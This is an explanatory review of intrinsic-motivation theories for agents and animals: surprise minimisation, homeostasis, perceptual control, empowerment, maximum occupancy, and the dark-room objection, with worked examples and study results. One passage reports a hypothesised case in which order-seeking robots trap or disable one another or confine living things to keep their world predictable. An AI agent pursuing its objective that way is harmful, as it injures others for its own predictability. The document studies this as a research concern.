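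Rhinehart and colleagues' own method, information capture, measures the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the whole world, including the parts it cannot see. In their example, an agent trained to make its observations predictable turns away from a goat, while an agent trained only to be certain where the goat is follows it around. Suppose the goat visits eight places equally often. The agent that follows it always knows where it is, so its belief at each moment has zero entropy, but its average belief over time is spread evenly over the eight places and has an entropy of 2.079 nats. If the agent builds a fence that keeps the goat in one place, the entropy of the average belief also falls to zero. Information capture minimises the entropy of this average, so the agent has a reason both to find the goat and to fence it in.

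In practice, the agent's score compares its current belief with its average belief so far in the episode, and adds a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration. A second policy explores places that the agent's model predicts badly, because an agent that has never discovered the particles has no reason to stop them. Rhinehart and colleagues tested each method in 150 episodes per environment. Agents using information capture found and stopped the particles, froze a bouncing box in a simulated room and shot approaching monsters in Doom. Agents that sought only information found and watched the moving objects but did not stop them.

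### Switching between order and novelty

SMiRL needed novelty-seeking to find the safe room, and several later designs also combine novelty-seeking with minimising surprise. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), two policies take turns. The first learns to create surprising situations for the second, which learns to bring them under control.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, a group that included Berseth, let the agent choose its own direction. Before each episode it decides whether to minimise or maximise surprise, and afterwards it rates the choice by

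feedback = |H − H(random)| / H(random)

where H is the entropy of the states in that episode and H(random) is the entropy that a random agent produces. If the random agent's entropy is 20, lowering it to 8 rates 0.6 and raising it to 22 rates only 0.1, so the agent comes to prefer minimising. The idea is that an agent whose entropy differs greatly from a random agent's must be controlling its world.

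They tried this in a maze and in a field of randomly moving butterflies. The surprise minimiser caught butterflies, which stopped them from moving about, but stood still in the maze. The surprise maximiser found its way through the maze and avoided the butterflies. The adaptive agent chose well in the maze, in Tetris and in a large field, where it caught more than half the butterflies. In a small field, however, minimising and maximising surprise changed entropy by about the same amount, and the agent settled on avoiding butterflies, which shows that control over entropy is not a reliable guide to what is useful.

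Their tests on video games support the same conclusion. In Atari's Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the surprise minimiser scored zero. In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, a random agent and an agent trained on the game's score experienced similar entropy, so playing well was not associated with either higher or lower entropy.

In 2026, *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* tested an agent called PRIME in small versions of the maze and the butterfly field. PRIME receives a reward for what it can still learn and a penalty for outcomes that stay unpredictable, so it should explore at first and seek order later without having to switch. The results are averages over 15 training runs.

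| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| RND (novelty seeker) | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL did only slightly better than chance with the butterflies and failed in the maze. PRIME did well in both, but by the end of training its success rate in the maze had fallen to 4%, because it had nothing left to learn and no reason to keep returning to the exit. RND also did well in both, so these two worlds do not show that an agent has to combine the motives.

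Reversing the goal, so that agents maximise entropy, does not solve the problem either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* describes a three-state world in which every agent that maximises the entropy of its states goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defends a more moderate version, in which three existing accounts of motivation all describe organisms that keep their entropy as high as certain constraints allow. This fits the fish that explores a whole lake but never leaves the water. But it is then the constraints that keep the fish alive, and the theory has to explain where they come from.

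Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes an environment with scarce resources, where an agent cannot keep up a stable routine forever because standing still would eventually use up its energy. This is only a proposed experiment, but it would test whether agents that seek stability fail because of the goal itself or because their worlds make idleness too easy.

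### Order as an addition to a task

Most practical uses of these methods keep the task reward and add a preference for order. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a simulated office where a controller sets hourly energy prices for the workers. With the SMiRL score weighted at 0.12, the controller learned in about 50,000 steps what otherwise took 110,000. A weight of 0.01 made no difference, and weights of 0.25 or more gave worse results than no SMiRL score. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) describes a method that rewards order in the agent's actions instead of in the states it visits, and reports steadier and more robust control.

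*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging comparison with live animals. Eight thirsty mice had to cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them. The mice succeeded in 86% of runs and simulated agents in about 80%, but the mice waited near the entrance and kept close to the walls, while the agents went almost straight to the goal. Adding a penalty for surprise did not make the agents more cautious. They behaved much more like mice when the researchers made each capture count 200 times as much in training and penalised actions whose value was uncertain.

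This was not a clean test of SMiRL, because the agents still received a reward for reaching the goal. Han and colleagues also measured surprise by how badly the agent's model predicted the next state, rather than by how rarely the agent had been in such a state before, as SMiRL does. Their measure penalises unpredictability more than disorder. Their printed formula has the opposite sign to SMiRL's and would reward surprise, although they describe it as a penalty.

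### Order for the agent, harm for others

The order an agent creates may harm other people or animals, even when the agent's own safety depends on order. In Arnold and colleagues' simulation, the workers' energy use became more consistent from day to day, but much of it moved to the hours just before prices rose. If many offices did the same, the resulting peaks in demand would be bad for the electricity grid. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to a cost missing from their simulation, not to SMiRL, and suggest changing the reward to spread out demand.

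Rhinehart and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which several robots, each trying to keep its world stable, would probably learn to trap or disable one another because a disabled robot is easy to predict. For the same reason, a robot among living things might trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce its uncertainty more. Fencing in the goat meets the agent's objective even if the goat has nothing to eat.

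## Control as the goal: homeostasis, perceptual control and empowerment

In another group of theories, control is the goal rather than a means, as it is for an agent that fences in a goat to keep its world predictable. Some hold that an organism keeps certain quantities, such as its temperature, at certain values. Others hold that it keeps its options open, whatever it may later do with them.

### Ashby's homeostat

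In the late 1940s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the *homeostat*, a machine that could regain its balance without instructions. It had four units, each with a pivoting needle whose position affected the currents that moved the other needles. When a needle swung too far, a switch in its unit jumped to another setting, which changed how the other units affected it. Each switch had 25 settings, chosen at random, so the four switches had 390,625 possible combinations. The machine kept switching until it reached a combination in which the needles returned to the middle after a push.

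Ashby saw the homeostat as a model of how animals adapt. An animal has *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood sugar, that must stay within limits for it to survive. If one leaves its limits, the animal tries something else, and otherwise it carries on as before. The homeostat has no reward and searches only for a setting that works, not the best one. It therefore keeps its variables within limits without minimising anything. But this blind search is practical only for small machines, since 40 units would have about 10⁵⁶ combinations of settings.

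### Why Powers said that behaviour controls perception

William Powers, an American medical physicist and independent scholar, made control the basis of a general psychology, *perceptual control theory*. In this theory, an organism has a *reference value* for something it perceives, compares the perception with that value, and acts to reduce the difference, or *error*.

Suppose someone has to keep a cursor on a mark while a computer secretly pushes the cursor sideways. The cursor's position is the hand's position plus the push. The person perceives the distance from the mark to the cursor, and the reference value for that distance is 0. At each step the hand moves by half the error, which is the reference value minus the perceived distance. The computer now applies a constant push of 8 millimetres to the right.

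| Step | Push | Hand | Perceived distance | Error | Next hand movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | −8 | −4 |
| 2 | 8 | −4 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | −6 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | −7 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The hand ends up 8 millimetres to the left and the cursor returns to the mark. If the push had been 3 millimetres to the left, the hand would have gone 3 millimetres to the right. The hand's movement varies with every push, but the person sees hardly any change. This is why Powers said that behaviour controls perception. The movements are only the means of keeping a perception at its reference value. With a reference value of 5, the same loop would hold the cursor 5 millimetres to the right of the mark.

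Friston and colleagues' simulated car also acted to cancel errors. But Powers's reference value is a goal rather than a belief, so he did not have to explain how wanting something could be a way of expecting it. His control loop also works without probabilities or a forecast of the next disturbance.

The controller still needs to act in the right direction. If the mouse is wired backwards, so that moving the hand left sends the cursor right, the same rule makes the distance grow from 8 to 12 to 18 millimetres. Something outside the loop then has to change the rule. Powers proposed that a process of random reorganisation does this, much like the homeostat's switching.

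### Evidence from tracking tasks

An article in The Psychologist lists three predictions of perceptual control theory. As long as control is good, there should be no reliable statistical relationship between what a person perceives and what they do. Experimenters should be able to discover which perception someone is controlling by disturbing several and seeing which disturbances the person counteracts. A computer model of the control loop should also match the behaviour of a particular individual.

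The worked example makes the first prediction plausible because, when the cursor is 1 millimetre from the mark, the hand can be at −7 or any other position, depending on the push. The second prediction matters because one display can serve several goals. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, asked 16 students to control one aspect of the same animated display, either a shape, a motion or a sequence. Someone who saw only the display could not tell which of the three a student was trying to control.

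Most of the evidence concerns the third prediction. Powers published his first tracking studies in 1978. According to *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors*, he showed that the cursor's speed was roughly proportional to its distance from the target a moment earlier. This is the rule in the example with a delay added. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, people used a joystick to keep a green bar between two red ones that moved unpredictably up and down. Models fitted to one person were specific to that person and had consistent settings. *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* compares the standard loop with one that controls where the target is about to be, which would help a person make up for slow reactions.

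These results support feedback control in tracking, but the evidence is limited. A systematic search found only 13 studies that had simulated tracking data with Powers's model, with 53 participants in total. The results are not unique to his theory either, because engineers in the 1960s had described human tracking as a response to error, using a more general equation. Tracking experiments also cannot show whether courtship or planning a journey works the same way.

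Tracking tasks also don't show where reference values come from, since the experimenter tells people to keep the distance at zero. A thermostat's user sets its reference value, but Powers held that organisms set their own through a hierarchy of control loops. A person who wants to drink sets a reference value for where the hand should be, and the loop that controls hand position in turn sets values for the muscles. The hierarchy explains every reference value except the highest ones, which Powers attributed to inheritance, as active inference does with its prior preferences.

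### Reward as a fall in need

A loop that corrects errors as they arise cannot plan. To reach a better feeding place, a hungry animal may have to leave its usual one and get hungrier on the way. Reinforcement learning can find such a route, but it usually takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined homeostasis with reinforcement learning by calculating reward from the state of the body.

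They treat the body as a point H, with one coordinate for each regulated variable, such as glucose, water or temperature. Each variable has a *set point*, its ideal value h\*. The animal's *drive* is a measure of how far it is from all its set points together:

D(H) = ( Σ |h\*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply drive rises with the size of a shortage. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers drive:

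r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of its deviations. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, discounted by one more step, with a plus sign. Collecting the terms gives

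return = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The bracket on the right is the discounted sum of deviations. The animal cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so the return is highest when this sum is lowest. The proof covers paths that end at the set point.

Suppose a bird starts with a drive of 6, γ is 0.9, and the bird can return to its set point in three steps by either of two routes.

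| Drive after each step | Discounted deviations | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2.90 | 5.71 | 6 |
| 5, 4, 0 | 8.60 | 5.14 | 6 |

The bird prefers the quick recovery. Without discounting it would have no preference, because the rewards and punishments along each path would add up to the same total. It would even be just as willing to take a path on which its drive rose to 20 before falling to 0, though it might starve on the way. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, which gives discounting a purpose that it lacks in most theories of reward.

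The shape of the drive function explains why needs compete. Suppose n = 4, m = 2 and one berry supplies one unit of food. For a bird that is four units short of food but has enough water, the berry lowers drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. If the bird is only two units short of food, the reward is 3. If it is four units short of both food and water, the reward is 4.3, because thirst reduces the berry's effect on drive.

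The theory also explains how animals prepare for a disturbance. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which cools the body. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal. An animal that has learned which response will keep later deviations small would warm itself in this way, but a loop that reacts only to present errors would not, because the body was already at the right temperature.

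Animals learn before their needs have been met, which complicates the theory. Thirsty animals in another experiment learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, although water by either route stopped them wanting more. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain estimates a reward from taste and other sensations in the mouth. The proof then holds only if the estimates are right on average. On this account, saccharin is attractive because its taste leads the brain to expect food that never arrives. To model overeating of rich food, Keramati and Gutkin had to add a bonus that does not depend on need.

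Keramati and Gutkin take a middle position between reward and cost. Their animal still learns from reward, but the reward is derived from a cost. That cost depends on physiology that researchers can measure separately from the animal's choices, which answers the complaint that reward is simply whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin also show that drive, D, equals surprise, apart from a constant, if the probability of each bodily state is proportional to e^(−D). They note that the free-energy theory makes reward redundant, whereas in their model the animal can reach its set point only by computing reward.

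*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later applied the theory to the craving for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extended it to feeding over long periods. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the theory does not yet explain rewards with no known set point, such as company and novelty, or why parents sacrifice themselves for their young.

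### Empowerment: how much an agent could do

Even an animal that cares only about stability has a reason to want options. Under Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. If eight disturbances each require a different response, an animal with only four responses cannot hold the outcome constant.

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed that organisms behave as if they were maximising their options. They called their measure *empowerment* and defined it as a *channel capacity*, the engineers' term for the most information that a line can carry. Here the message is the agent's action, and the receiver is the agent's own senses at a later time:

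empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of [ H(next observation) − H(next observation | action) ]

The term in brackets measures control by comparing forecasts made with and without knowledge of the action. Empowerment is the highest value this term can reach, regardless of how the agent actually behaves.

The first term rewards variety, because it is high when many different things could happen. The second is high when the agent cannot tell what its action will do, so it penalises unpredictable effects. The figures below, in bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats), are for a grid where an agent can move north, south, east or west.

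| Situation | Variety of outcomes | Uncertainty once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cell, four different next cells | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Corner | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Open cell where wind takes over half the time | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| Open cell where wind always takes over | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cage, where no action has any effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the corner, two of the four moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so there are three possible results and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If wind sends the agent to one of the four neighbouring cells at random, its position varies but it has no control over where it goes. An agent in a cage has no control either, although its position is perfectly predictable.

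*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains how the measure works over longer sequences of actions. If the effects of actions are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 bits in the worst places, where the agent could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, where it could reach 46.

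Empowerment also depends on whether the agent can sense the effects of its actions. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment is higher near the box, because the agent can leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the box does not affect empowerment. A box that the agent cannot push lowers empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent can see it, because the box blocks the agent's way.

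A dead agent has zero empowerment, so an agent that maximises empowerment avoids death without a separate instruction to survive. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution might have favoured such a motive because having options is a useful stand-in for reproductive success, which an animal cannot calculate. They also point out that an agent that only maximises empowerment will not go to a useful place that offers few options.

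Looking further ahead does not always help. In a small maze, an agent can reach every cell from any other within 100 steps, so if it looks that far ahead, all cells have the same empowerment and it has no reason to prefer one.

Empowerment also does not specify what the agent will do with its options. A bird could fly to the tree with the most exits and then stay there indefinitely. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that the way of choosing actions that gives the maximum empowerment is used to score a state, not to predict behaviour.

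### Surviving in order to keep moving

Rubén Moreno-Bote, Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and their co-workers take the opposite view, that organisms want to use their options and not merely have them. Their *maximum occupancy principle*, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, set out in full, says that an agent seeks as great a variety of future actions and states as possible. Food and safety matter only because they let it keep moving. The value of a state is the expected sum

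Σ γᵗ [ α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action) ]

The weights α and β set how much the agent values variety in its own actions and unpredictability in what follows from them. Once the agent dies, its only "action" is staying put, so its entropy remains zero.

Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.9. A bird can choose an exciting life, with four possible actions at every step but certain death after three steps, or a dull one, with two possible actions at every step forever. The exciting life has a value of 1.386 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 3.76 nats. The dull life has a value of 0.693/(1 − 0.9) = 6.93 nats because it continues forever, so the bird chooses it.

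Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in simulated worlds. In a four-room grid with food in every room, their occupancy agent roamed through all the rooms when it had energy to spare and went straight to food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, even though the experimenters made some of its moves random so that it lived about as long as the occupancy agent. In another world, a mouse had to lure a cat away from food by running round an obstacle. The occupancy agent ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, but an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

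With β above zero, an agent can also value the variety it creates for others. One agent shared its world with a pet that wandered at random and a fence that the agent could open or close. When the unpredictability of what followed counted as much as variety in its own actions, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time, even though closing it would have made the pet more predictable. But a short-sighted agent with β above zero may settle in a room where its moves have random effects. Agents that looked further ahead avoided the room because they could not reliably get food there.

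The agent in Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' theory maximises a discounted sum of what they call intrinsic rewards, although they say that they abandon reward maximisation. They abandon only reward that is fixed independently of the agent's policy. In their scheme, the same action in the same state brings less reward the more likely the agent was to take it.

### Three places to live

To see how these goals differ, imagine a well-fed bird that can live in one of three places, all of which keep its body at its set points. In the nest it can only sit. In the wood it can fly to any of four trees. On the ridge it can also set off in four directions, but the wind carries it to one of four rocks at random.

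| Place | Deviation from set points | Empowerment (bits) | Occupancy per step, β = 0 (bits) | Occupancy per step, β = 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wood | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ridge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A bird that only regulates its body, whether by Powers's loop or by Keramati and Gutkin's rewards, has no preference between the nest, the wood and the ridge. A bird that wants an orderly world, like SMiRL's agents, stays in the nest. A bird that seeks empowerment prefers the wood. A bird that seeks occupancy likes the wood and the ridge equally if only its actions count, and prefers the ridge if unpredictable results count too. An active-inference bird's choice depends on its prior preferences.

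When food is short, the three behave more alike. The regulating bird looks for food as soon as it is hungry. The occupancy seeker looks for food because starvation would end its movements. The empowerment seeker also looks for food if starvation falls within the number of steps it considers.

### Is there one principle behind them?

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Alex Kiefer proposes that organisms maximise entropy within constraints, an idea that covers empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy. In empowerment the constraint is that outcomes remain controllable, and in active inference it is that observations fit the agent's model. Kiefer also questions the experiments in which occupancy agents behaved more variedly than active-inference agents, because the agents could see the whole state of their world and so active inference's drive to resolve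 uncertainty had no effect. In a fuller version of active inference, the agent also keeps its choice between plans as open as its constraints allow, so it need not settle on one.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) reports a comparison that addresses both points. Each agent moved through a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Either source could be empty, and the agent could find out only by going there. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and the agent could store up to 30. The active-inference agent's only preference among states was to avoid running out of energy.

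The occupancy agent travelled between the two sources, while the active-inference agent stayed near one of them and lived a long time. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, possibly because it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then varied how strictly the active-inference agent chose the plan with the best score. At one setting, it chose about as randomly as the occupancy agent and lived about as long. It still travelled between the food sources only 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent, so randomness alone does not explain the occupancy agent's roaming. The design favours this result because the food sources were the only places with anything to learn. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference to explore more widely when many places are uncertain.

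Kiefer also objects to the way the simulations treat death. In them, a dead agent stays in one state for ever, which has zero entropy. A real body decays and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy, so death ought to attract an agent that seeks entropy. The occupancy agent avoids death, he argues, only because the modeller has already separated the agent and its actions from everything else. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote likewise trace their agent's survival to the way they model terminal states. When β is 0, a defender can answer that only actions count and that a dead bird performs none. But this answer depends on the separation Kiefer describes, since a wingbeat must count as an action and the wing's decay must not. When β is above 0, the defender must also say which changes in the world count as changes in the bird's state.

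## Why surprise minimisers do not sit in dark rooms: the main objection and the replies

A bird that wanted only an orderly world would stay in its nest. Real birds leave theirs, and this is the basis of the best-known objection to theories of surprise minimisation, the *dark-room problem*. The argument has four steps:

1. If organisms act to minimise surprise, they should prefer places where they can predict everything they sense.
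2. In a dark, silent room they can predict everything they sense.
3. They should therefore look for such a room and stay there.
4. They do not, so they do not act to minimise surprise.

The idea behind the objection began as a remark in 1992, when the mathematician David Mumford wrote that the cortex strives for perfect prediction and compared this to Nirvana, as Klein recalls in *What do predictive coders want?*. The objection is still in use. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published a version in 2024, which Lundh (2026) answers in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

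Defenders usually reject the second step. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, call the problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". A dark room produces unvarying sensations, but surprise depends on how probable those sensations are under the organism's own model. In a 2012 dialogue debating the problem, Thornton, Friston and Clark give the example of someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty. The empty ground is monotonous but still surprising, because the person expected a match.

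### Hunger makes the room surprising

The simplest reply is that an organism expects food and warmth as well as darkness. Suppose an organism expects darkness with probability 0.99 when it is in the room, and expects each of eight views with equal probability when it is outside. In both places, it expects to be well fed with probability 0.99 and hungry with probability 0.01. If its model treats sight and hunger as independent, its total surprise is the sum of its surprise at what it sees and its surprise at how hungry it is.

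| Situation | Surprise of the view (nats) | Surprise of the bodily state (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the room, well fed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| In the room, hungry | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.62 |
| Outside, well fed | 2.08 | 0.01 | 2.09 |

The hungry creature leaves the dark room to eat, but goes back as soon as it has eaten. The reply therefore explains why an animal leaves its burrow to feed, but not why it plays or explores. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature right. The creature's surprise there would remain at 0.02 nats forever, yet few people would want to stay.

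The reply also assumes that the creature never gets used to hunger. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone quote Klein's remark that someone lying in the room could predict hunger: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

Suppose the creature gives hunger a probability of 1% because it remembers 100 hours and was hungry in one of them, and it updates its expectations by counting. After 99 hungry hours in the room, it has been hungry for 100 hours out of 199, so the next hungry hour has a surprise of only 0.69 nats. The total surprise is now 0.70 nats for staying and 2.78 for going out and eating, because being well fed has become less expected. If someone opened the door then, the creature would stay and starve. Hunger can reliably drive it out only if its expectation of being fed never changes with experience.

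Timing is another difficulty. Klein (2020) notes in *Predictive Processing* that survival often depends on speed, and that a system driven by errors needs time to test and revise its guesses. If a lion is approaching, an animal may be killed before it reaches the right answer. Planning by expected free energy partly avoids this difficulty, because the agent scores outcomes before they happen.

### The world does not stay still

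In the 2012 dialogue, Friston argues that organisms evolved in a changing world, so their models must predict movement from one situation to another. Creatures that expect to stay in the dark can exist only where such a life is possible, as it is for animals that have adapted to caves.

This reply works when change reaches the room, for example when food runs out or a predator finds the entrance. Change that stays outside makes the room more attractive. If the view outside were always the same, the well-fed creature could leave with almost no expected surprise, but eight unpredictable views add 2.08 nats. SMiRL's agents learned useful skills in unstable worlds where they had no quiet room to retreat to or had to work to reach one.

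Constant, Friston and Clark (2024), in *Cultivating creativity*, apply the idea to human culture. They suggest that people build environments in which they keep meeting new problems, and that this leads their predictive minds to explore. They simulated agents that searched for rewards in a grid of 100 by 100 locations. Each agent had access only to its own location and the eight around it, and planned one step ahead. In some conditions the rewards moved on every trial, and in others the agents' beliefs about possible moves changed every ten trials.

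These simulations cannot explain why an agent leaves a dark room, because Constant and colleagues gave every agent a strong aversion to staying where it was. They acknowledge that a predictive agent can escape the room only if it already believes that it should.

### Curiosity and the long run

Active inference also scores plans by how much uncertainty they resolve. Lundh reports that Friston has said the first thing people do in a dark room is turn on the lights. If the room has one of eight equally likely layouts, seeing which one it is provides 2.08 nats of information. Once people know the layout, the light gives them no more information about it, so they have to go elsewhere to learn more.

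In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues use this to reply to Sun and Firestone, arguing that an agent must learn about its world to keep surprise low in the long run, even if learning raises surprise at first. But learning helps with this only if the agent will later face things it cannot yet predict. An agent in the Homeostatic Room could spend its whole life there at 0.02 nats an hour, so knowledge of the outside world would barely lower its surprise. It leaves the room because of the separate term for information gain, not because of the aim of keeping long-run surprise low.

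Seth and colleagues say that this term arises naturally from the mathematics and is not ad hoc. But three of the letter's four authors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, argued the opposite that same year in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*

Sun and Firestone also ask how far into the future the agent looks. Suppose exploring a wood adds 10 nats to a bird's surprise today but reduces it by 0.1 nats a day afterwards. Exploring lowers the bird's total surprise only if it plans more than 100 days ahead. A researcher who chooses the time span after watching the bird can explain its behaviour whether it explores or not. Some human behaviour seems not to improve prediction over any time span, such as when people replay a favourite song or a terminally ill patient takes a long-desired trip.

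Seth and colleagues accept that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail. They do not count this as a failure, because they regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, such as models of eye movements. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it means giving up the stronger claim Sun and Firestone were attacking, that minimising prediction error explains everything about the mind.

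### The dilemma about expectations

The replies so far do not settle whether the creature's expectations are learned or innate. If it learns them from experience, any monotonous life should satisfy it once it is used to that life. If they are innate, they explain why it leaves the dark room, but minimising surprise adds little to the explanation unless there is a limit on which innate expectations a theorist may assume.

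Thornton posed an early form of this dilemma in the 2012 dialogue. He imagined four robots that film football matches. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities in different ways, and each receives an image containing a blob of pink.

- The first robot expects the colours of ordinary solid objects. It moves about to get a sharper view of the blob and crashes into a barrier.
- The second expects images made of blobs, so it does nothing.
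- The third expects a fine texture. It wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag.
- The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

We cannot tell from the rule "minimise surprise" alone which robot will behave sensibly. Friston replied that natural selection, or a designer, would keep the robot with the lowest average free energy, and that each environment has a single best model. Clark objected that many species live in the same wood, and asked which of them is the best model.

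Sun and Firestone direct their version of the objection at Friston's claim that dark rooms are surprising because people do not expect to be in them. This claim solves the problem, but the theory could explain the opposite behaviour equally well. If a creature gives a probability of 0.01 to being in a dark room, every hour there adds 4.61 nats of surprise, and it will leave even the Homeostatic Room. If it gave that probability to being outdoors instead, it would stay inside.

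They compare this to a dispute between the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behaviour, and said that people who talk to themselves reinforce themselves. Chomsky answered in 1959 that this kind of reinforcement explained nothing, because it could account for anything a person did. The claim that people dance because they predict they will not stay still has the same fault.

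Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, reach a similar conclusion about *predictive processing*, the wider family of theories in which the brain works by reducing the errors in its predictions. They conclude that it has an unrestricted number of adjustable parts and is a modelling tool rather than a unifying theory. Researchers have not yet set the missing limits in practice. Torresan and colleagues found that researchers had paid "hardly any attention" to how modellers should specify an agent's preferences.

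### Optimistic predictions

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that expectations are not arbitrary, and that the deepest ones come from what the body needs. An animal therefore keeps expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine. Other expectations gain precision through habit, or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a political expectation has temporarily become more precise than the bodily one. Expectations can also weaken, as when a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics finds that she is not and gives up that goal.

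On this view, once researchers have specified an organism's body, starting expectations and surroundings, all its behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This is the right kind of answer to the dilemma because researchers must fix the expectations in advance. However, Sun and Firestone complain that readers cannot tell from either reply what evidence should make them more or less confident in the theory.

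They also argue that calling predictions "optimistic" reintroduces desires. An ascetic may expect a day of solitary meditation, and someone else a feast with friends. Each prediction is optimistic only because of what that person wants. Evolution cannot easily account for the difference, since both people belong to the same species.

Pessimistic predictions are even harder for the theory to explain. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may take less money along. If people act to fulfil their predictions, this person should drink more. A defender can reply that the prediction is a forecast and lacks the precision needed to drive action. But then precision has to distinguish what people want from what they merely expect, and the theory needs a way to measure precision independently of behaviour.

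Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024) that the replies to the dark-room problem draw on two different theories, one that uses only optimistic predictions and one that has separate preferences. An example from Klein shows the advantage of separate preferences. A prediction such as "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must persist through long periods of thirst, or the person would revise it instead of drinking. But it must change at once when the person learns that the water is contaminated. An agent with separate preferences can simply stop preferring that water.

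### Models that need not be accurate

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, trace the paradox mainly to the old assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. If a creature's only aim were an accurate model, an empty place would be ideal. In *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019), they propose that models describe the links between sensing and moving that matter for behaviour. A simple creature's model might contain only the expectation that light will get brighter. In a dark room this expectation is false, and the creature moves until it comes true.

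This removes the paradox for creatures with such models. But because their expectations no longer have to match the world, it also removes one possible limit on what they expect. Baltieri and Buckley write that goal-directed behaviour arises when the model predicts rewarding states. To learn which false expectations a species has, a biologist would then first need to know what is rewarding for it, yet active inference was supposed to make the notion of reward unnecessary.

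### What could support innate expectations

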